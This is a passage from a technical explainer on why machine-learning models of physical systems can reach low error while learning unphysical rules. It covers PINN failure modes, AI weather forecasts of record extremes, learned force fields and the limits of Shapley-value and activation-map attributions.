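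Training favored the substitute on small grids because it scored better there. Beach and colleagues built a network whose first layers could compute vortices exactly. With those layers fixed, the network did much worse than freely trained versions on grids less than 16 spins wide, and it overtook them only at a width of about 32 (roughly 1,000 spins). When the layers started at the vortex calculation but could change during training, the network stopped computing vortices on small grids and continued to compute them on larger ones. With random starting weights, it never learned to compute vortices, even on grids 72 spins wide, although the vortex calculation scored better on large grids.

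### A patchwork of local rules

Some models have no single rule, right or wrong. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four large language models, which are trained to continue text, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They found which units mattered by replacing parts of a model's activations with those from a different arithmetic prompt. About 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough to achieve most of the model's accuracy on a given operation.

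Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to simple patterns. One unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others become active for patterns such as an even first number. The answer 158 gets the highest score because many units each raise its score slightly, although no single unit computes it. Switching off all the units for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems.

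Column subtraction works for any pair of numbers, but the patchwork of rules in Llama3-8B sometimes failed in a test where no number exceeded 1,000. The wrongly answered sums matched more units, on average, than the correctly answered ones, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected failures on sums that too few rules covered. The units' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker when the model failed. A patchwork's failures can lie anywhere among the inputs, including between training examples, so unlike the small-angle pendulum law, it may have no boundary beyond which it fails. A network trained on planetary orbits can likewise imply a different force law for each sample of orbits.

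A model can learn a proper algorithm instead of a patchwork. Nikankin and colleagues cite small networks that did so when trained only on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Llama3-8B reads a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn, so models that read single digits might work differently. The researchers also chose the patterns themselves, so what they describe as separate rules may be a more unified computation in the network.

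*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) considers a similar possibility for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. One of GraphCast's internal features follows hurricanes, but it might only detect strong rotation at certain latitudes. However, when MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened the feature, the predicted storms changed in physically consistent ways.

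### Weather outside the record

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They score very well on average. Messori and colleagues note that GraphCast beat HRES, the centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But a warming climate keeps producing weather outside the historical range. HRES also makes approximations, but its equations for the motion of the air do not depend on which temperatures have occurred before.

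Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The test covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events, according to Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. HRES forecast the records better than the AI models, which underestimated how often records would occur and how extreme they would be, particularly for heat.

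Results for individual events are less consistent. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) found the forecasts of GraphCast and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, comparable in quality to those of HRES. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues list the same heatwave as a case where AI models did worse and conclude that results often depend on the event.

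Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. The AI models compared give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 40 °C and a 90% chance of 30 °C, the best such forecast is 31 °C, even though neither outcome has that temperature. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, without averaging out its extremes. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken also favours models that readily predict extremes, because their false alarms fall on days that aren't scored.

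Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. Each comparison covered about 1,200 earlier values, so in an unchanging climate roughly one temperature in 1,200 would be a record, which is about as rare as the state in the R² example.

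| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records divided by forecast records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the ratios are for three days ahead. A ratio of 1 means the ensemble predicts records as often as they occur. The AI ensembles come close to 1, while the physics-based one predicts too few records and the corrected version predicts too many. The AI ensembles also scored better overall at predicting records.

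The AI ensembles' advantage depends partly on the reference used for the true temperature. Those results use ECMWF's operational estimate. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles did about as well as the physics-based one, and did worse on records for some forecast times. The two references contain 795,818 and 622,799 records, but share only 317,268. The AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although every ensemble missed many more records there. Between 50% and 52% of the station records were hotter than any AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

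These results make it hard to argue that AI models cannot forecast record heat. They are weaker evidence about states unlike anything in the training data, because a record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, and the model has learned from both cities. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they tested only one variable in one year. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang's team is now also testing ensemble models and suspects that they have similar limits. The remedies listed in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release on the Zhang study (KIT, 2026) include adding simulated extreme events to the training data, which would supply some of the missing states.

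The split between what AI models get right and wrong is clearer for tropical cyclones. Messori and colleagues found that the models consistently predict cyclones' paths well but often underestimate their strength. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the path but predicted winds that were too weak, an error the physics-based model did not make. The choice of reference matters here too, because judging a model's intensity forecasts against ERA5 instead of the official storm records can reverse the verdict.

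Wessel and colleagues consider the question open for cyclones beyond the historical record, partly because such storms are too rare for reliable statistics. Researchers can get around this by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on the removed events. They can then measure how much a good forecast of an extreme storm depends on similar storms in the training data, without waiting for a record-breaking storm.

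## How a model comes to break physical law at low training error

The plain pendulum network whose energy drifted had a low loss because the loss compared only predicted and true rates of change, one example at a time, and had no term for energy. A loss penalises only what a researcher writes into it, and only at the points where the program evaluates it. Researchers can write the physical law into the loss, as they do with a physics-informed neural network (PINN), but a badly wrong function can still have a very low loss.

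### The terms of a PINN loss

A PINN represents the solution of a differential equation. Its input is a time, or a position and a time, and its output is the value of the solution there, such as the temperature of a rod at one place and moment. For a single quantity u that changes as u′ = f(u) from a known starting value u₀, the loss is

L = λ(u(0) − u₀)² + (1/N) Σ (u′(tᵢ) − f(u(tᵢ)))².

The first term penalises a wrong starting value. The second averages the square of the residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation, over N chosen times, called evaluation points. The program finds u′ by differentiating the network, so it needs no measurements after the start. If u also depends on position, another term penalises errors at the boundaries, such as the ends of the rod. Researchers who have measurements can add a term for them.

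The weight λ sets how much the starting value counts. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) gives every term a weight of 1. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of what PINNs' internal activations represent, uses 100 for the starting and boundary terms and 1 for the equation.

The exact solution makes every term of the loss zero. But a network of finite size usually only approximates that solution, so training ends at a small positive loss. A very different function may have a loss just as small.

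### A false solution of the logistic equation

The logistic equation describes growth that levels off, such as a population filling its habitat:

u′ = u(1 − u), with u(0) = 0.01.

The true solution passes one half at about t = 4.6 and reaches 0.996 at t = 10. The constant u = 0 also satisfies the equation everywhere but misses the starting value by 0.01, so its loss is 0.0001 with λ = 1. A network that approximates the true solution has a lower loss only if its typical residual is below 0.01, which is 4% of the largest growth rate.

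Setting λ to 100 raises the loss of u = 0 to 0.01. But the constant u = 0.01 has the right starting value and a residual of only −0.0099, so its loss is 0.000098 for any λ. The curve u = 0.01e^(−t) also starts at the right value, and its loss over ten units of time is even lower, about 0.00002, although it decays toward zero when it should grow a hundredfold.

A longer time interval makes this last curve look better, because nearly all its error occurs in the first few units of time and the rest of the interval adds points where the residual is close to zero. Over a long interval of length T, its loss is about 0.0002/T. Over a single unit of time, its loss is 0.00017, and the true solution only climbs to 0.027, which is easy for a network to fit.

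Those figures assume evenly spread evaluation points. Putting half of them in the first unit of time raises the decaying curve's loss more than fourfold, to 0.000088. If the points lie only at t = 1, 2, …, 10, a curve that starts at 0.01, drops to zero before t = 1 and stays there has a loss of exactly zero, the same as the true solution's.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends monitoring the parts of the loss separately, because a small total can hide a large violation in one of them. This would help with u = 0, whose error at the start looks tiny but is 100% of the starting value. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in heat conduction, where a PINN's residual was nearly zero although its temperatures were far from the exact ones,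 and calls this "residual hallucination".

### Pendulums that stop swinging

A fixed point is a state in which a system can stay forever, such as u = 0 or u = 1. A pendulum has one fixed point where it hangs straight down and another where it balances upright. In *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) trained PINNs on a frictionless pendulum one metre long, whose small swings take about two seconds each. In each setting, they trained 100 networks from different random weights and counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 15%.

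| Time interval and setup | Success from 25° | From 100° | From 175° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 5 seconds, 16 evaluation points instead of 64 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 5 seconds, 256 evaluation points | 0% | 100% | 35% |
| 5 seconds, larger network | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| 7.5 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.5 seconds, larger network | 49% | 84% | 1% |

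Most of the smaller network's failed runs drifted towards the hanging position, which would require the pendulum to lose energy. A frictionless pendulum cannot do this. Other runs drifted towards the upright position, including 20% of the larger network's runs from 25° over 7.5 seconds. Standing upright takes about 21 times the energy of a pendulum released from 25°.

Increasing the weight on the starting state helped only a little. At five seconds, a tenfold weight raised the success rate from 0% to 11% for releases from 25°, and from 0% to 6% for releases from 175°. With a weight of one tenth, success fell from 98% to zero even on the short runs from 25°.

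Rohrhofer and colleagues also tested whether the false solutions had a lower loss than the true ones. They used y′ = y(1 − y²), which behaves like the logistic equation near zero, and built the starting value into the network's formula so that it was always correct. Some networks received ten correct values during the first half of training and then continued on the equation alone. These networks found the true solution, which showed that the architecture could represent it. Networks trained without those values settled near zero, and when the starting value was close enough to zero, they reached a lower loss than the correct networks. In such cases a better optimizer would not help, because minimizing the loss leads away from the true solution.

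### Why training stops at the wrong solution

Many failures have a less fundamental cause, and researchers disagree about what it is. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, studied equations with simple known solutions. One was the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which carries a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. For β above 10, the PINN's error approached 100%. Another was a faster logistic equation, u′ = 5u(1 − u), at every point along a line, with starting values that formed a hump of height 1. The network predicted values near zero everywhere, for an error of 98%.

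Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the equation term makes the loss surface so rough that training gets stuck. They showed that the network was flexible enough by getting good results from the same design with different training. Starting with a slow wave and raising its speed in stages reduced the error at β = 30 from 90% to 2%. Solving the logistic problem in short steps, with the end of each as the start of the next, reduced the error from 98% to 7%. The improvement from short steps fits the pendulum results, where shorter intervals were much easier.

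Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blamed rounding instead. Neural networks usually store numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. The optimiser that many PINN researchers use stops when its steps become very small, and with 32-bit numbers it stopped too early. Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed on the convection equation, switched it to 64 bits and continued training. The error fell steeply while the loss fell slightly, with no loss barrier between the failed solution and the more accurate one.

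| Equation | Error with 32-bit numbers | Error with 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Logistic, along a line | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of an alloy) | 97% | 1.6% |

Some of these failures were visible in the loss. On the logistic problem, a prediction near zero misses the hump, so the 32-bit network's loss was still 0.199, high enough to show that something was wrong. On the convection equation, however, the loss was 0.013, which is small for an equation whose terms reach 50.

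The logistic example with u(0) = 0.01 shows how both explanations can be partly right. If a network gradually scales up from u = 0 to the true curve, it meets a barrier: at half the true height its loss is about 0.022, more than 200 times the loss at zero. But the network could also move through exact solutions of the equation that start from a value c below 0.01. These have zero residual, so with λ = 1 the loss comes only from the error in the starting value, which shrinks as c approaches 0.01.

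| Starting value c | Value at t = 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.000098 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.000081 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0 |

The loss falls all along this route, but it hardly changes at first. The final value goes from 0 to 0.69 while the loss improves by only 2%, so an optimiser that stops when progress is slow may never get that far.

Andersen and Matsubara found that higher precision was not enough when there were few evaluation points. Xu and colleagues had used 10,201 points, but with only 144, a 64-bit network failed on the wave equation. Its residual dipped at the evaluation points and was large between them, much like the logistic curve that drops to zero before t = 1. Andersen and Matsubara therefore describe the failure as overfitting. Their remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual at each point as well as its size, so that the residual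 must also be low nearby. Combined with 64-bit numbers, this reduced errors on the four equations in the table at least tenfold compared with earlier methods, and used far fewer points.

They make an exception for the Allen–Cahn equation, where the loss at new points stayed close to the training loss and higher precision solved most of the problem. So the two groups have probably found different faults that produce similar-looking results.

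Overfitting is easy to check for, because the equation's residual should be zero at any new point. Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, trained one network on a fluid equation up to t = 1, with an error of 3.9%. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the error was 32% and the mean squared residual rose from 0.0002 to 0.33, which was a clear sign of the problem. But checking the residual at new points would not expose the solution u = 0 in the logistic example, because u = 0 satisfies the equation everywhere.

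Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, address that case by penalising unstable fixed points, which a real system leaves after the slightest disturbance. For a single quantity, the penalty at each evaluation point is

exp(−(u′)²/ε) × max(f′(u), 0).

The first factor is close to 1 only where u hardly changes. The second is positive where small disturbances grow. For the logistic equation, f′(u) = 1 − 2u, so the penalty applies at u = 0 but not at u = 1. The penalty also applies to the true solution during its slow start, but Babic and colleagues reduce it to zero by the middle of training.

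With the penalty, the success rate on the equation y′ = y(1 − y²) rose from at most 10% to 100% in every setting, over intervals of 11 to 15 time units. For the Duffing oscillator, which has two resting places, it rose from zero to between 40% and 70% over the longest interval. In one predator–prey setting, every run failed with or without the penalty. The penalty also would not stop a model from predicting that a frictionless pendulum comes to rest at the bottom, because small disturbances there do not grow.

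### A neural part that hides a wrong equation

A hybrid model combines an equation from physics with a network that supplies what the equation lacks. Suppose researchers model a pendulum as

d²θ/dt² = −a sin θ + g(θ),

where g is a network and a is the strength of gravity, whose true value is 1. With a = 2 and g(θ) = sin θ, the sum is still −sin θ, and so is the sum for any other a if g(θ) = (a − 1) sin θ. The data determine only the total, and a researcher who reads a as the strength of gravity could get any number. Penalising large values of g solves the problem here because the equation can fit the data without any help from the network.

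If the equation has the wrong form, the network has something to compensate for. Take a river basin where 3 mm of rain falls each day, 1 mm evaporates and 2 mm flows into the river. The water stored in the ground stays at 100 mm. A hybrid model leaves out evaporation by mistake:

dS/dt = P − kS,

where S is the stored water, P the rain and kS the river flow. With a fixed k, the flow would rise towards 3 mm a day. But suppose a network adjusts k each day and learns to set it to 2/S. The predicted flow is then exactly right every day, while the store gains 1 mm a day that in reality evaporates. After a year the model holds 465 mm, and k has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0043.

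The model would score perfectly on river flow. It also conserves water, since everything that enters either leaves or stays in the store. The error becomes serious when the rain stops, because the model's river can draw on more than four times the water that exists. Measurements of soil moisture or groundwater could reveal the error earlier because they test the hidden store directly.

### Forces that do not come from an energy

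Chemists simulate molecules and materials by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny distance and repeating this many times. Learned models make the force calculation much faster than quantum mechanics does. Usually such a model predicts an energy V for each arrangement of the atoms and takes the forces from its slope:

F = −∇V.

When a model derives the forces from an energy, moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work, because the energy is the same at the start and the end. Some newer models predict the forces directly, which is faster. Their designers expect the network to learn energy conservation from the data.

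A small error can defeat this. Consider one particle in a plane, with a true force of (−x, −y) that pulls it towards the centre. A model predicts

F = (−x, −y) + ε(−y, x), with ε = 0.001.

The second part points around the centre, so it cannot be the slope of any energy function. The error is 0.1% of the true force everywhere, so the model would do very well on a test of forces. But a particle circling anticlockwise gains energy on every turn, at the same rate as the energy-creating pendulum on small swings, and a particle circling clockwise loses energy. In a long simulation, the atoms could heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

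Bigi (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined direct-force models in simulations and concluded that researchers should use them with great care, because their failure to conserve energy is hard to monitor and correct. A model that predicts only forces has no matching energy to track. Bigi still recommends training a model on direct forces first, which takes little compute, and then fine-tuning it with forces derived from an energy. Using both kinds of force together in the simulation avoids the unphysical effects and keeps almost all of the speed.

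### What built-in constraints guarantee

Deriving forces from an energy is a hard constraint, which the model satisfies for every setting of its parameters. A penalty in the loss is a soft constraint, which the model can violate if doing so lowers the other terms. A hard constraint prevents violations, but only of the property it covers.

Rohrhofer and colleagues built conservation of mass into a PINN for water flowing past a cylinder. The network predicts a function ψ, and the two velocities are

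u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x.

The velocities u and v are derived from a stream function ψ, so ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0 whatever ψ is, and the flow never creates or destroys water. At the speed used, a real flow sheds vortices from alternate sides of the cylinder. The network received data for half of the first cycle and had only the equations after that. Its flow settled into a steady pattern without vortices, which is an unstable fixed point. Its minimum equation loss was 0.00008, lower than the 0.0002 for a network that had data throughout and predicted the vortices correctly.

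Energy conservation leaves just as much room. Take any function V of a pendulum's angle, let the law of motion be d²θ/dt² = −V′(θ), and define the energy as E = ½ω² + V(θ). Then

dE/dt = ω(d²θ/dt² + V′(θ)) = 0.

The true law has V = 1 − cos θ, but the small-angle law, with V = ½θ², also satisfies the constraint, although it gives the wrong force at large angles. Even V = 0 satisfies it, and that describes a pendulum without gravity, turning at constant speed. The constraint excludes the term εω that made a pendulum gain energy, but the data still have to determine V in every state that matters. The energy-conserving network of Greydanus and colleagues had some energy error on the pendulum because such a network conserves the energy it has learned, which can differ from the real energy.

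A constraint therefore narrows the choice of model more when fewer functions satisfy it. For the two water pipes, requiring that the outflow always equal the total inflow forces both weights to be 1 and leaves only the correct law, so a constraint can sometimes be used to distinguish between models that fit equally well. For the pendulum, infinitely many functions V remain. The constraint must also be true of the system. If the real pendulum has friction, a model of this form cannot reproduce the slowing in the data, even with further training.

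## Checking which inputs the predictions rest on

When no built-in constraint rules out unphysical solutions, researchers can train a model and then check which inputs its predictions depend on. An attribution method does this for one prediction at a time by dividing the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction, among the inputs. If an input's share has the opposite sign to the one expected from physics, the model may be unphysical.

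### The Shapley formula

The best-known way to make this division comes from game theory, where it splits a team's winnings among the players. Let p be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in a set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when input i becomes known. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes over all orders. Two inputs have only two orders, so

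φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

As Grojean and colleagues note, this is provably the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal values.
- Null player: an input that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two games, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

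The formula uses v for every possible set of inputs. There are 1,024 sets for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20, so programs such as SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, often use only a sample of these sets. The axioms do not specify what to assume about the inputs outside S.

### Two answers for the same pipes

The three models of the joining water pipes, with weights (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), fit the same records perfectly because the second flow was always twice the first. Each model predicts an outflow of 6 for the state (2, 4) and 3 for the baseline state (1, 2), which leaves a difference of 3 to divide between the pipes.

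One option is to vary the inputs independently, so that an unknown flow keeps its baseline value whatever the other flow is. Then v(1) is the prediction at (2, 2), and v(2) is the prediction at (1, 4). For the weights (−1, 2), these are 2 and 7, which gives

φ₁ = ½ (2 − 3) + ½ (6 − 7) = −1,

φ₂ = ½ (7 − 3) + ½ (6 − 2) = 4.

The other option is to preserve the correlation found in the records, where a first flow of 2 always came with a second flow of 4. Knowing either flow then reveals the other, so v(1) and v(2) are both 6. Each pipe gets ½ (6 − 3) + ½ (6 − 6) = 1.5, whatever the weights.

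| Weights | Prediction at (2, 2) | Prediction at (1, 4) | Shapley values, inputs independent | Shapley values, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (−1, 2) | 2 | 7 | (−1, 4) | (1.5, 1.5) |

With independent inputs, the correct law gives each pipe a value equal to the extra water it carries. An engineer would question the values under (−1, 2) and (3, 0). Under (−1, 2), the first pipe carries an extra litre per second but gets −1, which implies that adding water reduces the outflow. Under (3, 0), the second pipe carries two extra litres per second but gets 0.

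Keeping the correlation hides all this. The calculation then uses only the states (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the three models agree, so it cannot distinguish them. It also gives the second pipe an attribution of 1.5 under (3, 0), a model whose output does not depend on that pipe. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v, and knowing the second flow changes the expected prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that the version of SHAP that keeps correlations can give large attributions to irrelevant inputs.

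Treating the inputs as independent exposes the difference because the calculation then runs the models at (2, 2) and (1, 4), states that appear in no record. This makes it a small extrapolation test. A strange result there matters only if the system can reach such states, so the engineer has to know the plumbing. If someone can close a valve on one pipe, the ratio of the flows can change and the fault is real. If a single pump drives both pipes and keeps the ratio fixed, all three models are right in every state the system can reach, and the minus sign is harmless.

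Mixing inputs can also produce unphysical states, such as air with the temperature of a winter night and the moisture of a tropical afternoon, which is far more water vapour than cold air can hold. A weather model's output for such air is more or less arbitrary, and so are any attributions that depend on it.

### Ranking the variables in a Higgs search

Grojean and colleagues applied Shapley values to boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts particle collisions through a series of yes-or-no tests on their measured variables, and boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. They wanted to measure how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with bottom quarks, using collisions that produce a Higgs boson and a pair of bottom quarks. These collisions are extremely hard to pick out because background processes produce particles with similar energies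 and directions. The trees can separate the two by using combinations of variables, where simple cuts on the variables fail.

Grojean and colleagues used SHAP to give every variable a value in each collision, then averaged the absolute values to rank the variables for the whole model. A variable can rank high even if its distribution looks much the same for signal and background, because its Shapley values include its effect in combination with other variables. The ranking confirmed that the trees use several variables together to separate the processes. It also identified the variables that contribute most, so a physicist can compare them with theory.

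But such a ranking is a weak test for unphysical solutions, because averaging absolute values removes the signs. In the pipe example, the correct law would give the pipes scores of 1 and 2, and the law with the negative weight would give them 1 and 4, so both would rank the second pipe first. The values for individual collisions keep their signs, so a physicist looking for faults would do better to start with them. The ranking also describes the trees rather than nature. Physicists usually train such classifiers on simulated collisions, and a variable may rank high because the simulation has a relationship wrong.

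Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, used SHAP in a similar way on a network trained with data from a known law of metal deformation. In that law, the stress is

σ = E (ε − εᵖ),

where ε is the total strain, εᵖ is the plastic strain (the part that remains after the load is gone) and E is the stiffness. SHAP ranked plastic strain as the dominant input. This agrees with the law, but it would also agree with many wrong laws in which plastic strain matters most. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah conclude from this and other analyses that their networks learned the underlying physical mechanisms and were not merely fitting curves. The ranking alone cannot support that much.

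### Choosing networks for a disordered chain

An interpretation method is more convincing when it separates good models from bad ones with the same test score. Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks* with the Su–Schrieffer–Heeger model, a chain of sites, grouped in pairs, that an electron-like particle can occupy. The particle tunnels between the two sites of a pair with strength v and between neighbouring pairs with strength w. If v is smaller than w, the chain is in its topological phase and has two states with almost zero energy, concentrated at its ends. If v is larger, the chain is in its trivial phase and has no such states. The end states survive moderate disorder in the tunnelling strengths, so they are a reliable sign of the phase.

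Each input was a grid of numbers giving the probability of finding the particle at each site, with one column per state in order of energy. In the topological phase, the end states fill the two middle columns, with high values at the top and bottom. Cybiński and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks with the same design and settings but different starting weights. They trained them on clean chains, leaving out those close to the transition, with v/w between 0.8 and 1.2. They then tested the networks on clean chains over the whole range and on chains with randomly varying tunnelling strengths, from no disorder to very strong disorder. A network counted as a success if its typical error across all the disordered chains was below 0.2, where the correct answer is 0 or 1. They repeated the experiment with a little disorder in the training data.

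| Training data | Result on disordered chains | Networks | Accuracy, clean test | Accuracy, disordered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chains only | Success | 5 | 95.5% | 84% |
| Clean chains only | Failure | 95 | 97% | 55% |
| Slight disorder added | Success | 22 | 94.7% | 86% |
| Slight disorder added | Failure | 78 | 97% | 61% |

Most networks did hardly better than guessing, which would give about 50%. Picking the network with the best score on clean chains would not have helped, because the networks that failed scored, if anything, slightly better on them.

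Cybiński and colleagues looked for the cause with class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute to a classification. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a set of small images, A₁, A₂ and so on. The network takes the average of each one, multiplies it by a weight αₖ and adds up the results to get a score for a class. Averaging and adding can happen in either order, so apart from a constant,

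score = Σ αₖ × average(Aₖ) = average of (Σ αₖAₖ).

The combined image Σ αₖAₖ therefore divides the score among positions. To make the map, a program sets the negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class, and enlarges the image to the size of the input. The enlarged map is blurred because each position in the last layer depends on a patch of the input. As a check, Cybiński and colleagues trained a network on artificial grids of faint random values. Half of the grids also had bright pixels where the end states would be, and the map correctly highlighted those pixels.

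For most of the real networks, the maps were dark at the end states and bright elsewhere, such as at states about one quarter and three quarters of the way up the energy order. This explains how a network can be right on clean chains and wrong on disordered ones. In a clean chain, many states gradually change shape as v/w changes, so a network can infer the phase from a combination of them. With even mild disorder, at 0.15 in units of w, the shapes of these other states no longer reliably indicate the phase, but the end states still do. Cybiński and colleagues don't know why networks learn to use the combination. They suggest the cause may be the penalty on large weights, which discourages dependence on a single feature, or gradual training, in which many weak features reinforce one another.

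A network whose map highlighted the end states was more likely to succeed, but there were exceptions in both directions.

| End states prominent in the map | Accuracy on disordered chains |
|---|---|
| No | 50.3% |
| Yes | 90.1% |
| Yes | 52.3% |
| No | 91.7% |

Cybiński and colleagues used principal component analysis to examine the two exceptions. The second-to-last layer of a network converts each chain into a list of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most, and a plot of the first two gives a rough picture of which chains the network treats as similar. In the network with 91.7% accuracy, the clean chains formed two separate clusters, one per phase. Chains with disorder of 0.15 and 0.5 fell in the same clusters, and chains with stronger disorder moved gradually away from them. In the network with 52.3% accuracy, the clean chains did not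 form two clear clusters, and chains with disorder of 0.5 were already in a separate region.

The main advantage of this check is that it doesn't need the correct answers for the disordered chains, which nobody would have in a real application. But two networks are too few to show how often it works, and good networks are so rare here that the check would have to reject nearly all the bad ones to be reliable. If it passed 80% of the good networks and only 10% of the bad ones, then out of 100 networks trained on clean chains, it would pass 4 of the 5 good ones and 9 or 10 of the 95 bad ones, so about 70% of the networks that passed would be bad. Training on slight disorder as well raises the number of good networks to 22, and about 70% of those that passed the same check would then be good.

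The maps also became unreliable on disordered chains, where physicists would most like to use them. Even with slight disorder, the maps varied a lot between nearly identical chains and lost the mirror symmetry of the input, although the predictions stayed correct. Converting each input number into a row of 100 on-or-off values, like the marks on a thermometer, made the maps sensible again. However, none of the 100 networks trained this way succeeded on disordered chains, and each took about two hours to train instead of about a minute. A simpler approach, which applied a nonlinear method related to principal component analysis to the raw data without any trained network, separated the two phases in the disordered chains better than most of the networks did.

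Yin and Ong (2026), in *Machine Learning of Topological Insulator and Anderson Insulator*, extended the experiment to a chain with additional long-range tunnelling, which has three phases. They trained ten networks on clean chains, this time using matrices of correlations between sites as inputs. With random tunnelling strengths, the predicted map of the phases stayed accurate up to a disorder strength of about 3, when the average tunnelling strengths lay between −2 and 2. Random energies at individual sites break the symmetry that protects the end states, and the predictions failed when the strength of this disorder was 0.1. When Yin and Ong combined the two kinds of disorder, a strength of just 0.01 in the site energies was enough to make the predictions fail. Principal component analysis again revealed the problem, because chains with random site energies did not overlap with the clean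 ones, unlike chains with random tunnelling.

Yin and Ong call this failure physically correct, because the three phases are no longer well defined once the symmetry is broken, so there is no right answer to predict. That seems doubtful for a disturbance of 0.01, which would probably leave the end states almost unchanged in most chains. The networks may instead depend on some detail of the clean data that the symmetry guarantees and a tiny disturbance removes.

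### Positive attributions and negative effects

An input can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the prediction. The pendulum's restoring force, for example, is sin θ, which is 0 at a baseline of zero degrees and 0.5 at 150 degrees. The angle is the only input, so its attribution must be the whole difference, +0.5. Yet at 150 degrees the force falls as the angle grows, with a slope of −0.87. A wrong law with a force of 0.191θ (θ in radians) also gives 0.5 at 150 degrees, so the angle gets the same attribution, but this force rises with the angle. We therefore can't tell the two laws apart from this attribution.

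Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which multiply each input's change from the baseline by the model's average slope with respect to that input along a straight path from the baseline to the state being explained.

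Suppose a researcher uses such an attribution to decide between two possible behaviors near an example, such as whether the prediction rises or falls with a certain input. Let a be the chance of a correct decision for the least favorable model that rises, and b the chance for the least favorable model that falls. Then

a + b ≤ 1.

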